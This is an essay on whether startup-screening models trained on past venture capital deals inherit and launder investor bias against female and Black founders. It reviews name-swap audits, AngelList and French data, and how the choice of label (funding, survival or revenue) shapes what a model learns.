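# Whether an Algorithm Trained on Past Investment Deals Can Inherit and Launder Investor Bias

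## How investors choose startups and how models learn from their choices

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young companies in return for shares. A venture capital (VC) firm invests money from limited partners, which are mostly institutions such as pension funds. A business angel is a private person who invests their own money. Some of these investors now find and rank startups with models trained on deal data, which record which startups got funding, from whom, how much, and what became of them. If past investors passed over women and members of ethnic minorities for reasons that had nothing to do with their companies, a model trained on those investors' choices may do the same, and the result may look neutral because the score comes from a computer. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how investors choose and on what the records of their choices contain.

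### From introduction to investment

VC firms have traditionally found startups through introductions from former colleagues or founders they have already backed, or by searching for them directly. The founder sends a pitch deck, a short set of slides on the product, market and team. The firm screens these decks and rejects most of them. It then carries out due diligence on the few remaining companies by checking their accounts and contracts and asking experts and other investors what they think. A committee of the firm's partners decides whether to invest, and the two sides negotiate the price and terms. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into similar stages and adds a last one, in which the firm monitors and helps the company it now partly owns.

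Venture investors fund few of the companies they consider. NVCA (2026), the trade association of the US venture industry, counted 15,352 deals worth $320 billion in 2025, but most went to companies that already had venture investors. In the first nine months of 2025, 4,154 US companies raised venture money for the first time, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*. One firm that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed runs about a thousand leads through its software every week, or roughly 4,000 a month. Another estimates that only the top 5 to 7% of teams receive a partner's direct attention.

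At the earliest stages, called pre-seed and seed, a company may be no more than a team with an idea, so investors have little to examine except the founders. Arthur Rock, one of the first US venture capitalists, held that three things mattered: "people, people, and people". Investors told Hellmann and colleagues that they judge founders in conversation by whether they seem authentic and curious and how they respond to an uncomfortable question. They call this judgment gut feeling, by which they mean something closer to pattern recognition from long experience than to emotion. It may well be skilled, but it is hard to check because a startup can take many years to succeed or fail. It also leaves plenty of room for investors to prefer people who resemble those they already know. According to Invezz's *Why the AI funding surge is distorting the ecosystem for female founders?*, which draws on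 PitchBook data, men make up 82% of decision-makers at US firms that manage at least $50 million.

### What a deal database holds

Many VC firms subscribe to the commercial databases Crunchbase and PitchBook. These list companies, their founders and executives, their funding rounds and each round's investors, as well as the amount and valuation when disclosed.

Many of these entries rest on rules of thumb. The quarterly Venture Monitor (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026) classes a round as pre-seed if the company is under two years old and has had no earlier institutional investment, unless the round goes by another name. If a regulatory filing is for less than $10 million and the investors are unknown, the round is generally recorded as seed. Money that comes with a place on an accelerator programme, a short course for new startups, does not count as a deal. Price data is incomplete, and the gaps are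 not random. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan notes in the report that undisclosed terms often accompany rounds in which the valuation has stayed flat or fallen. Even a correct entry can mislead. Hinchliffe (2026), in *A record year for female founders wasn't quite what it seemed*, points out that Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, counts as female-founded because Lucy Guo co-founded it, although she no longer has an active role there.

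The biggest omission from deal databases is refusals. If a founder pitches to forty firms and all of them decline, there is no deal, so the database doesn't record who met her, what they asked or why they declined. VC firms keep their own call notes and past committee decisions, which a model-builder inside a firm can use, but these cover only the companies that firm looked at.

### How a model learns from past deals

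Most models of this kind are built with supervised learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples with known answers. Each example here is a past startup. The features are the information the model uses, such as the founder's university or the number of engineers the company has hired. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as "was funded" or "survived five years". During training, the computer searches for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features.

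Logistic regression, one of the simplest versions, gives each feature a weight. The model multiplies each feature *x* by its weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer scores every past company and adds up the penalties for its errors. If the label is "was funded", the penalty for a funded company is −ln(score), which is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. For an unfunded company, the penalty is −ln(1 − score). The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats the process until the total stops falling. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much more complex calculation, but it is trained on the same principle.

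Suppose, using invented numbers, that training produces a constant of −3 and weights of 1.5 for a founder who has sold a company before, 1.0 for a degree from one of ten listed universities, and 0.2 for each engineer hired in the past six months. A founder with a sale, a listed degree and five new engineers gets *z* = 0.5 and a score of 0.62. An otherwise identical founder without the degree gets *z* = −0.5 and a score of 0.38. A firm that uses such a model usually sets a cut-off score below which nobody looks at the company. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first founder goes through to a human reader and the second does not.

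The degree has a weight of 1.0 because founders with those degrees in the training data got funding more often than their other features would explain. The degree may go with an ability that investors were right to value, or the investors may have studied at the same ten universities and enjoyed meeting others who had. Either explanation would produce the same labels, and so the same weight.

### How far firms use such models

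Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of VC firms that use AI tools. Ronco and Barontini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations*, surveyed 458 European venture capitalists and received 31 replies, 23 of them from investors with at least half their investments in Italy. AI adoption in this group had risen markedly since 2022, and screening was the most common use. But the 6.8% response rate is too low to support an estimate for the industry, and firms that use AI may have been more likely to reply.

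Hellmann and colleagues studied a narrower group in much more detail. Between May and December 2025, they interviewed 30 people at VC firms that already made substantial use of AI, mostly in Europe and North America. They found that AI speeds up sourcing and due diligence while people still make the final decision, but they note that these early adopters may not represent the industry.

In sourcing, the software combines feeds from PitchBook, Crunchbase and similar vendors with public sources, and looks for signs of progress such as a new incorporation, a burst of job advertisements or rising web traffic. Most of the data-driven firms then apply scoring and ranking models with explicit cut-offs. The firm with a thousand leads a week uses these to cut them to a few dozen. In due diligence, large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text, do much of the work. They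 turn pitch decks and call transcripts into searchable notes and draft parts of the investment memo. Some founders have begun to adapt by rewriting their websites around the keywords they believe the software favours. *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* (Robbins, 2026) reports that VCs now treat a founder's use of AI in emails and pitch decks as a screening test in itself.

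Some firms score founders with a points system rather than a trained model, giving credit for seniority, an earlier company sale, a place on an accelerator programme and backing by highly regarded investors. Even if partners set the points by hand, accelerator places and investor backing reflect other people's selection decisions. One quantitative fund in the study by Hellmann and colleagues goes further and replaces the founder's own features with the track record of the company's earlier investors.

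Several interviewees told Hellmann and colleagues that models trained on historical venture data may favour founders similar to the ones investors have already backed, and that this affects both who gets a score and how high it is. Some firms hide gender from the model. Others give less weight to elite universities and famous employers, or accept more false alarms to avoid filtering out unusual founders.

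Nearly all the firms reserve the final decision for a human investment committee, partly because limited partners expect a person to answer for it. There were two exceptions. One firm's committee consists of two partners and the model, and considers a deal only when the model's assessment is positive. The other has no conventional committee and invests when several models agree, on terms fixed in advance and never as the lead investor. Even at the other firms, a human committee can't correct bias in earlier screening. If software has cut 1,000 companies to thirty, the partners have no say over the 970 it removed, however fairly they choose among the rest.

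### Who gets the money now

The latest PitchBook-NVCA figures cover the United States through 30 June 2026. The row for mixed teams below shows the figures for companies with at least one female founder minus those for all-female teams.

| Founding team | Share of money, 2025 | Share of money, first half of 2026 | Share of deals, 2025 | Share of deals, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All female | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
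| Mixed | 33.8% | 56.4% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| At least one woman | 34.9% | 57.1% | 16.2% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent gain in 2026 for women who found companies with men came from a few very large rounds. US venture investment reached $412.7 billion in the first half of the year (Garfinkle, 2026), and rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of it (Dina, 2026). PitchBook-NVCA attributes the jump in the female-founder total to Anthropic, OpenAI and the prediction market Kalshi. All-female teams raised $2.9 billion in 383 deals.

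The share of money is also sensitive to how the compiler treats a single company. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and Capital Concentration Define 2025 for Female Founders* puts the 2025 share for companies with at least one female founder at 27.7%, about seven percentage points below the Venture Monitor's 2025 figure. The difference is probably due to the report excluding OpenAI's deals, as the previous year's edition, *2024 US All In*, did.

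The deal columns matter more for training a model, because each company is usually one row of the data, whether it raised one million dollars or ten billion. In training data on recent US deals, roughly one row in twenty would be a company with an all-female team. Among companies raising venture money for the first time in the first half of 2026, 78.2% had all-male teams. These figures don't prove that investors were biased, because they don't show how many women looked for funding or what they were offering.

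### The argument in four premises

The case against models trained on past deals comes down to four claims.

1. Past investment decisions were biased: investors gave less to women and to founders from ethnic minorities than to other founders with equally promising companies.
2. Training on records of those decisions can carry the bias over into a model.
3. Withholding the founders' gender and ethnicity from the model does not stop this, because other features carry much of the same information.
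4. People take the model's output as neutral, and this shields the investor who relies on it.

The first three together support a claim of inherited bias, which is a disadvantage for a group in the model's output that comes from bias in the human decisions it was trained on. Adding the fourth makes the claim one of bias laundering, in which the biased judgment passes through a process that hides its origin. This gives the investor plausible deniability, the ability to credibly deny responsibility whether or not the denial is true.

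Each premise could be false independently of the others. If the first is false, a faithful copy of past decisions has no bias of this kind to inherit. The second is only that training *can* carry bias over, and how often it does will depend on the label and on which companies are in the data. Firms that hide gender from their models are assuming, at least in part, that the third is false. The fourth could be true even of a fair model, so evidence that people defer to scores is not evidence that the scores are biased. Some limited partners want a person to answer for each investment, which is a possible objection to the fourth premise. But their demand applies only to companies the firm invests in, so it doesn't cover founders whose scores fell below the cut-off.

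## Whether past investment decisions were biased

All-female teams received 5% of US venture deals in 2025. That share can't show whether investors were biased, because it doesn't account for who looked for funding or how promising their companies were.

Färber and Klein (2021), in *Are Investors Biased Against Women?*, analysed 4,854 European companies on Crunchbase that had raised seed money between 2008 and 2018. Companies with a woman among the founders had raised a median of about $162,000, against $265,000 for companies founded only by men. They conclude that gender bias exists, but acknowledge that Crunchbase doesn't list rejected proposals. Crunchbase also rarely gives the amount a company was looking for, so women may have asked for less. Ewens and Townsend (2017), in *Are Early Stage Investors Biased Against Women?*, report that on AngelList, a website where startups look for investors,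 companies led by women typically sought $530,000 and companies led by men $690,000.

AngelList's records also include companies that tried to raise money and failed. Women led 15.8% of the 17,780 US startups that Ewens and Townsend studied there. Much of the gender gap therefore exists before any investor chooses, although some women may not try to raise money because they expect a refusal.

### Three kinds of bias

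Economists distinguish several reasons why an investor might treat two equally promising founders differently.

The simplest form of bias is dislike of a group, which economists call taste-based discrimination. For example, an investor might expect a woman's payments company to earn as much as a man's, but back the man because he would rather work with men. He will sometimes lose money because he will also pass over women whose companies are better. A preference for one's own group does similar damage when most investors belong to the same group.

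Statistical discrimination means judging a person by the average of their group because the investor can't observe the quality that matters. Suppose an investor knows that founders from some immigrant community have, on average, fewer contacts among corporate buyers. If he marks down a founder from that community who spent ten years selling to those buyers, he misjudges her even though his belief about the group is accurate.

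An exaggerated stereotype overstates a real difference. Suppose 12% of male software founders and 9% of female ones have sold a company before. An investor who thinks of experienced founders as men may act as though almost no women had sold one, and attribute a woman's earlier sale to luck. This also costs him money, but he doesn't know it, and better evidence might change his mind.

Statistical discrimination satisfies the first premise of the argument, since the founder with ten years of sales contacts gets less money because other people lack such contacts. This holds even though some people would not call it a bias, on the grounds that the belief behind it is true.

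Some investors admitted to unfavourable beliefs about women when Koch, Berger and Kuckertz surveyed 361 venture capitalists using a questioning technique that conceals each person's answer. According to IMD's *The cost of venture capitalism’s inherent gender (and other) biases* (2026), 30.0% of the men and 16.2% of the women devalued women's participation in founding teams. The figure was highest among seed-stage investors, at 35.9%. An investor can hold such a belief without acting on it, so the survey can't establish whether it affects their investment decisions.

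### Replies to unsolicited emails

The cleanest test of how investors act is a name-swap audit, in which researchers send out applications that are identical except for the name or another sign of identity. Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), in *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, ran one in the autumn of 2018. They invented 50 startups, had professional investors check that the pitches were convincing, and sent about 80,000 emails to some 28,000 venture capitalists and business angels. Each pitch had four possible senders, such as Adam Jensen, Adam Liu, Jennifer Jensen and Jennifer Liu, and the researchers randomly chose which one each investor heard from.

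Investors sent an interested reply to 4.47% of emails sent under women's names and 4.08% of those sent under men's names, a relative difference of 9.5%. Senders with East Asian surnames received about 6% more interested replies than those with White-sounding surnames. Male investors also favoured women, so the gender difference did not come only from female investors. Because the names were assigned at random, hidden differences in company quality cannot explain the results.

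But an interested reply commits an investor to very little. Of the 3,407 emails that received one, 2,095 led to a request for the pitch deck and only 152 to a proposal to meet in person. The preference for women came from the deck requests, not the meeting requests. Unsolicited approaches make up only about a tenth of venture capitalists' deal flow, according to an earlier survey that Gornall and Strebulaev cite, and most completed deals begin with an introduction. All the fictitious founders were students at prestigious universities, which gave investors less reason to judge them by their group's average. The experiment also took place a year after a series of harassment scandals at venture firms. Gornall and Strebulaev accept that the result might have been different a few years earlier, and much of the deal data available for training is older than that.

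In *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry*, Zhang (2020) repeated the exercise during the Covid-19 pandemic with more than 17,000 venture capitalists around the world, and tracked whether they opened each email and how long they spent on it. Female names raised the opening rate by 1%, and by 10% at impact funds, which seek a social benefit as well as a profit. In March 2020 investors spent 24% less time on emails from senders with Asian names than on emails from senders with White names, but from April they spent 10% more. If investors' treatment of a group can reverse within weeks, an audit from one autumn is a poor guide to how investors treated that group over twenty years of deals.

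### From first interest to investment

Zhang's other experiment helps explain how investors could welcome women's emails and still fund fewer women. Zhang asked US investors to rate startup profiles they knew were invented. The investors had a reason to answer truthfully, because an algorithm would use their ratings to match them with real startups. A computer assembled the profiles at random, so the founder's gender had no connection with the quality of the company.

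Across all the profiles, Zhang found no explicit bias on average against women, Asian founders or older founders. But investors favoured founders from these groups when they were unlikely to contact the company, and disfavoured them when they were likely to contact it. Because a firm invests only in companies from the top of its list, its investments could be biased even if its ratings were fair on average.

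Investors also became less interested in female founders as they grew tired, which Zhang takes as a sign of unconscious bias. Those who preferred not to contact female founders expected women-led startups to rank about 16 percentiles lower on financial returns than men-led startups, while those who preferred to contact female founders expected women-led startups to rank about 8 percentiles higher. The two groups can't both be right, so at least some of these investors misjudged the average difference.

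Zhang tested for dislike separately by giving each investor a $15 gift card and letting them donate part of it to a startup team. A donation earns no return, so beliefs about profit shouldn't affect it. Male investors gave $3 less to female founders than to similar men, and female investors gave women $7 to $10 more. The experiment's main weakness is that it involved relatively few investors, who had all agreed to take part in research and knew its purpose. Zhang argues that this would make them hide bias, so the true level is probably higher.

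Ewens and Townsend observed investors risking real money on AngelList, though without random assignment. Investors there can share a startup's profile with someone else, ask for an introduction to the founders, or invest. They were less likely to do each of these for companies led by women.

| Outcome on AngelList | Led by a man | Led by a woman |
|---|---|---|
| A male investor shared the profile | 14% | 4% |
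| A male investor asked for an introduction | 18% | 14% |
| An investor identified as male funded the company | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Any investor funded the company | 13.7% | 11.4% |

These are raw rates. After Ewens and Townsend controlled for the company's sector, location and fundraising target, and for the founder's education and experience, women were still 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points less likely than men to raise money from a male investor. The average rate was 3.3%.

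Female investors, who made up only about 8% of active investors, were more likely to share, approach and fund the companies led by women. This is good evidence against the possibility that these companies were weaker in some way that investors noticed and the researchers could not, because female investors should then have avoided them too. It is not conclusive, because female investors may themselves have favoured women.

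The last row of the table matters most for a model trained on deals. When the two researchers counted only investors they could identify as male, women's chance of funding was less than half of men's. When they counted every investor, women's chance was about a sixth lower than men's. They could identify the investor's gender in only 27% of successful rounds, so the larger gap is based on a minority of the deals. A model whose label is "was funded" would learn from the smaller gap.

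These results can't quite be reconciled by saying that investors treat women fairly at first contact and unfairly later on, because male investors on AngelList made fewer introduction requests to women. Those requests are free and private, and they come before any conversation. The difference from the email experiment may be partly due to the period, since the AngelList startups date from 2010 to 2015, and partly due to the elite universities in the experiment. The AngelList comparison may also have missed something about the companies, a problem the email experiment avoided by assigning names at random.

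Some direct evidence comes from pitches. Kanze, Huang, Conley and Higgins (2018), in *We Ask Men to Win and Women Not to Lose*, analysed the question sessions at a startup competition in New York. Investors mostly asked men about what they might gain, such as new customers, and women about what they might lose, such as existing ones. Startups that faced mainly questions about losses went on to raise much less. The sessions alone can't show that the questions caused this, because investors may have asked about losses where they saw more risk. In an experiment by Brooks and colleagues, described by Gornall and Strebulaev, 68% of viewers chose a video pitch narrated by a man over one narrated by a woman, though the viewers were not investors. In the published version of *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev recommend that future research focus on networks and in-person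 meetings.

### Whether women face a higher bar

If investors demand more of women than of men, the women they fund should do better than the men they fund. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. *Are Early Stage Investors Biased Against Women?* (Ewens and Townsend, 2020) reports that, among startups in which male investors expressed interest, those led by men did worse than those led by women. In an earlier version of the paper, only 4.6% of the companies that raised money had gone public or been acquired by late 2016, so the evidence on success was still thin.

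Hebert (2023), in *Gender Stereotypes and Entrepreneur Financing*, found something similar in France, using tax files and a large survey of firms founded between 2002 and 2018. On average, new companies founded by women did worse than those founded by men. But among companies with venture capital, those founded by women were more likely to still exist after three years, and their revenue grew faster.

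Outcome tests have a well-known flaw. One group's funded companies can do better on average even when investors hold both groups to the same bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors fund every company with at least a 10% chance of success, whoever runs it. Half the funded companies led by men have a 10% chance and half have 30%, which averages 20%. Half of those led by women have a 10% chance and half have 50%, which averages 30%. To detect a higher bar for women, one has to compare the weakest funded companies in each group, and these are hard to identify. The flaw is a concern in France because the women who enter male-dominated sectors are more educated and have more experience of founding companies than other female founders. Even a sound outcome test can't distinguish dislike of women from an exaggerated stereotype about them, since either would raise the bar.

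Hebert's comparison between sectors is more informative about the kind of bias. In sectors where men start most of the companies, women were 26% less likely than men to raise money from outside shareholders and 48% less likely to raise venture capital. These figures compare companies founded in the same year, county and exact sector, after adjusting for the founder's education, experience and ambition to grow. In sectors where women start most of the companies, the gap closed.

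The French pattern is what would result if investors thought women don't run industrial software companies, whereas a dislike of women should affect funding in every sector. Hebert argues that investors project the traits of the average female founder onto women who don't share them. Lyonnet and Stern have since measured how far investors overweight founder traits of this sort. Other explanations are possible. Only 19% of French sectors are female-dominated, which presumably leaves fewer funded companies to compare, and women may differ from men in ways the survey didn't cover. Hebert calculates that these unmeasured differences would need to explain about twice as much as everything already in the model to account for the gap.

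### Black founders

The email experiments did not test for bias against Black founders. Gornall and Strebulaev considered including them but decided that investors would not recognise the names as Black. They had found 34 founders on Crunchbase called Jackson, a surname that most often belongs to Black Americans, and people who judged the founders' race from photographs identified only one as Black. The research on Black founders therefore compares real companies, with the difficulties that involves.

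In *Funding Black High-Growth Startups* (2022), Cook, Marx and Yimfor used photographs, names and manual checks to classify US founders by race. The final version (2026) covers more than 160,000 founders and investors. Black-owned companies make up 3.1% of those with venture funding and raise half as much as others. The economists attribute much of this gap to Black founders having fewer of the usual markers of success, such as patents or earlier startups.

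That explanation doesn't entirely rule out investor bias. Investors are right to value patents and earlier startups if these predict success. But a founder whom investors refused ten years ago has no earlier startup, so counting earlier startups may partly reflect past bias. In the 2022 version, Cook and colleagues also found that Black founders were less likely to have worked or studied at the same places as the investors active in their field. This could reduce their chances of funding even if every investor treated each founder they met impartially.

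Black partners at venture firms invest more in Black founders, and those investments succeed more often. Cook and colleagues think this is because the partners share networks with the founders and can better tell strong ones from weak ones. Investors who can't tell them apart tend to treat them all as average, which is statistical discrimination against the strongest founders. The 2022 version also found no statistically clear gap in funding rounds after Series B, when a company has a longer record to judge. The economists suggest that some investors start with mistaken beliefs and correct them.

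The source of the data on race can reverse the result. Yimfor (2025), in *The Invisible Majority*, identified 8,564 Black founders on Crunchbase, of whom only 12.6% appeared in the site's voluntary diversity listing. When all of them were included, companies with only Black founders were 8.7 percentage points less likely to raise venture money than comparable companies with no Black founders, against an average rate of 26%. When only the listed founders were counted as Black, companies with only Black founders appeared 19 points more likely to raise it. The listed founders had better credentials and connections, and investors who promoted the listing had backed many of them. A firm that used this listing to check its past deals for racial bias could conclude that it had favoured Black founders.

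Investment in Black founders also varied by year. Yimfor estimates that their share of venture funding reached 9% in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, and fell below 2% in 2021. In *Minimum Viable Signal*, Marx, Wang and Yimfor found that the increase came mainly from investors who had never backed a Black founder before, and that few of them did so again.

Other founders don't ask for funding because they fear refusal. *Black and White* (Fairlie, Robb and Robinson, 2022) followed 4,928 US firms that started in 2004. Black-owned firms began with less capital and did not catch up over eight years. Differences in credit scores, wealth, education and other characteristics explained only about a third of the initial gap. Black owners were about three times as likely as White owners to say they had needed a loan but had not applied for fear of refusal. Even Black owners with credit scores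 in the top quarter reported this fear more than twice as often as White owners with below-average scores. Most of the difference in capital was in bank credit, and most of these firms were not candidates for venture capital. But if the same fear keeps founders away from investors, they will be missing from records of pitches and deals.

### The bias in a deal record

A record of early-stage deals from the past two decades probably contains bias against women, which most likely entered between an investor's first look at the company and the first investment. The evidence also suggests bias against Black founders, but it is less certain because much depends on how one treats the missing patents and earlier startups. For Asian founders, the results are too mixed to predict even the direction of any bias.

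Mistaken beliefs probably account for more of the bias than dislike does. Ewens and Townsend lean towards explaining it by dislike, or by a preference for one's own gender, and the donation results in Zhang's study suggest that some dislike exists. But dislike doesn't easily explain why the gap for women closes in female-dominated sectors, or why the gap for Black founders fades in later rounds. Both patterns would appear if investors couldn't judge unfamiliar founders, or exaggerated what is typical of those founders.

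Nobody can tell from the record of past deals alone which kind of bias it contains, and a model-builder could not correct for the bias by subtracting one fixed amount, because the gender gap in funding varies. Women were about a sixth less likely than men to get funding across AngelList. In France, they were about half as likely as men to get venture capital in male-dominated sectors, but there was no gap in female-dominated sectors.

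## What the model is trained to predict

How much of this bias a model inherits depends first on its label, the outcome it is trained to predict. If the label is "was funded", the model learns to predict investors' decisions directly. A label such as "still in business after five years" reflects those decisions only to the extent that funding helped companies survive, which can range from hardly at all to almost entirely.

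### A thousand invented companies

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 startups, men lead 800 and women lead 200. The same share of each group would succeed if investors treated them alike. But investors fund 10% of the companies led by men (80 companies) and only 5% of those led by women (10 companies).

Someone trains a model on these records with "was funded" as the label. To keep the arithmetic short, the only feature is the leader's gender, though in practice a founder's university or work history can partly reveal gender too. All 800 men then get the same score *s*, and their total training penalty is −80 ln(*s*) − 720 ln(1 − *s*). This is lowest when *s* equals the share of men who got funding, 80/800 or 0.10. The same calculation for women gives 10/200, or 0.05. Women score half as high as men for equally good companies because these are the scores that fit the records best.

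The label could instead be "succeeded". Assume for the moment that 5% of companies succeed whether or not anyone funds them. Forty companies led by men and ten led by women then succeed, so the model gives every company a score of 0.05. The investors' bias is still in the database, but the model doesn't learn from it.

That assumption is unrealistic, because startups seek funding in the belief that it will help. Suppose instead that funding raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%. Among the companies led by men, 16 of the 80 with funding succeed and 36 of the 720 without it, for a total of 52 out of 800, or 6.5%. Among those led by women, the expected numbers are 2 of the 10 with funding and 9.5 of the 190 without it, for a total of 11.5 out of 200, or 5.75%. A model trained to predict success now scores women lower, although their companies were just as good to begin with.

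If *p* is the share of a group that gets funding, *u* the chance of success without it and *v* the chance with it, then

success rate = *u* + *p* × (*v* − *u*)

The gap between men and women is therefore the gap in funding multiplied by the effect of funding, which here is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. The relative size of this gap depends on how easily a company can succeed without investors. The table keeps the funding rates at 10% and 5% and varies the rest.

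| Chance of success without funding | Chance with funding | Success rate, led by men | Success rate, led by women | Men's rate divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 5.75% | 1.13 |
| 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 1.95% | 1.49 |
| 0% | 20% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.00 |

In the last row no company succeeds without investors, and the success label is exactly as biased as the funding label.

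Even with the small gap in the second row, a firm that set its cut-off at 0.06 would consider all 800 men and none of the 200 women. Real models use many other features that spread the scores out, so a gap of this size would mostly affect companies close to the cut-off.

### Predicting who gets funded

Cassion, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Investors Embrace Gender Diversity, Not Female CEOs*, trained models to predict funding using only facts about the founders, to find out how heavily such models would rely on gender. Their data covered 48,676 companies on Crunchbase, about 10% of them led by a woman. The models predicted whether a company had reached a priced round, in which investors buy shares at an agreed price, or had so far raised only angel, seed or similar money. The features included the leader's gender, the gender mix of the team, the number of founders, their universities,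 and their earlier companies and exits (company sales or stock market flotations).

Several of the models used decision trees, which sort companies by a series of yes-or-no questions, and one can calculate how much each feature contributes to the sorting. In a single decision tree on worldwide data, whether a man led the company contributed the most, at 25.6% of the total. The share of founders from top universities and the existence of an earlier exit contributed 18.8% each. The leader's gender also ranked first in a random forest, which combines many trees. It also ranked first on US data, though in the single tree it contributed only slightly more than the number of earlier exits (19.34% versus 19.29%). In a more elaborate tree model, the top feature was whether the team was all male on US data and the number of founders on worldwide data.

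Rankings like these depend partly on how the researchers divided the information into features. Tree models split importance among overlapping features, and earlier exits appeared in the data as three separate features. Their combined importance might have exceeded that of gender in some of the models.

The models were also poor at predicting funding. A model's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen company with the label than to a randomly chosen company without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The models that Cassion and colleagues trained got between 0.53 and 0.58, so gender often contributed the most to what little predictive ability they had.

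A model that is nearly useless for choosing between companies can still have a large bias and put every woman below the cut-off. In the invented example, the model that gives every man twice the score it gives every woman has an AUC of only 0.55, because most pairs consist of two men, who tie.

Cassion and colleagues recommend leaving the founders' gender out of such models. This may help, but it leaves the label as it was.

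### Predicting revenue in France

To compare a model of funding with a model of success, researchers need to know what became of companies that investors never backed. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, had this information for France. They matched tax files to the same survey of new founders that Hebert used, which gave them 121,936 companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010. They had more than a hundred facts about each company at its start, and left out industries in which venture capital played almost no part.

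Their main model predicted a company's revenue five years after its founding, with zero for companies that had closed. They trained it on the first three groups and tested it on the 37,353 companies from 2010. French companies report their revenue to the tax office whether or not they have investors, while investor returns exist only for companies with investors. Exits are visible for other companies too, but VC firms push the companies they own towards an exit to get their money back. Lyonnet and Stern argue that a model trained on exits would therefore tend to select the sort of companies that investors already prefer. The third row of the table above describes this problem.

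Venture capital can raise revenue too, but only about 0.3% of these companies received it, which makes revenue a much cleaner label. Men were about four times as likely as women to get venture capital, but the gap in *p* was only 0.3 percentage points. Under the formula, even if venture capital raised the chance of reaching some revenue target by 15 percentage points, it would widen the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching that target by less than 0.05 points.

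Lyonnet and Stern compared the 120 VC-backed companies in the 2010 group with the 120 companies for which their model predicted the highest revenue.

| Founders who were | All new companies | VC-backed | Highest predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| Graduates of an elite school | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |

The companies the model chose did much better than the VC-backed ones. Fewer of them closed within five years, and more of the survivors reached very high revenues. The model's choices were also less concentrated among elite graduates and in Paris. The increase in women from 9% to 14% is less impressive than it looks, because out of 120 companies it means about 17 instead of 11.

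Women's share was still only half their share of all founders. A model that predicts success won't necessarily select men and women in proportion to their numbers, and Hebert found that new French companies founded by women did worse on average. That may be because of the sectors women chose, how large they wanted their companies to become, or worse treatment by banks and customers. Using revenue as the label keeps out most of the bias of venture investors, but not the bias of others who affect a company's revenue.

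### A model that mimics investors

Lyonnet and Stern trained a second model on French companies to predict which of them had venture capital. Nanda (2025), in *Discussion of “Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices”*, calls this the "mimic VC" model to distinguish it from the one that predicts success. A VC firm that trains a model on the label "was funded" is also building a mimic.

The mimic had an AUC of 0.77. When the researchers cut its features down to the founder's gender, age and education, its AUC was still 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. When they cut the success model down to the same three features, the companies it chose did substantially worse. The founder's demographics therefore predicted investors' choices better than they predicted success.

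The mimic's scores also predicted venture backing almost as well after the researchers accounted for each company's predicted success. Most of what the mimic had learned was about investors' preferences and had little to do with the companies' likely success.

To measure these preferences one by one, Lyonnet and Stern estimated an equation with two predictions of success in it:

chance of VC backing = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (prediction from all features) + *b*₂ × (prediction from gender alone)

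The prediction from all features already includes any relationship between gender and success, alone or in combination with other features. If investors gave gender only that much weight, *b*₂ would be zero. A positive *b*₂ means they gave it more, which the researchers call overweighting. The researchers then repeated the analysis for other traits.

About 0.32% of the companies had venture capital. Male founders were 0.14 percentage points more likely to have it than their predicted success would justify, a gap equal to 43% of the average rate. The gap was 0.68 points for graduates of elite schools, who were about three times as likely to get backing as their predicted success would justify, and 0.31 points for companies in Paris, which were nearly twice as likely. The researchers found no sign that investors overweighted the founder's age or nationality. The nationality result is weak evidence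 about ethnic bias, because many members of ethnic minorities in France are French citizens.

The figure for men may be too low. In this part of their work, Lyonnet and Stern measured success by exits, the measure that best explained investors' behaviour. If venture backing leads to exits, men's higher exit rate partly results from investors having favoured them, and the equation counts that part as justified.

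It may also be too high, because the survey doesn't record who looked for venture capital. If fewer women did, investors would back fewer of them even without bias. Nanda points out that an ideal study would cover all the companies that approached a given VC firm. Lyonnet and Stern partly addressed this by limiting the success model's choices to companies that resembled VC-backed ones, for example in having founders who reported difficulty raising money. Its choices still did better than the investors', though by less. They also argue that founders who don't seek venture capital may be responding rationally to investors' past choices. A mimic would learn the lower rate for women under either explanation.

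Nanda's more basic objection is that investors may not want what the success model predicts. The way VC firms pay their partners can lead the partners to prefer a 1% chance of a billion to a certain ten million. The main model predicted the logarithm of revenue, so growth from one million to ten million counted as much as growth from ten million to a hundred million. An investment that looks like a mistake on this scale might be a sensible gamble for an investor who needs only one enormous winner. Lyonnet and Stern had tried other labels, including whether a company was in the top 5% by revenue. The companies chosen using that label also outperformed the investors' choices on every measure except exits.

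That answers part of the objection, but the sample also contains few companies that might become enormous. Nanda notes that about 60% of the French companies survived five years, compared with 40% of US startups, and that at least 35% had a bank loan, compared with 16% of US startups. Many were probably ordinary small businesses. I would not use the French figures to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere, though the direction fits what Ewens and Townsend found on AngelList.

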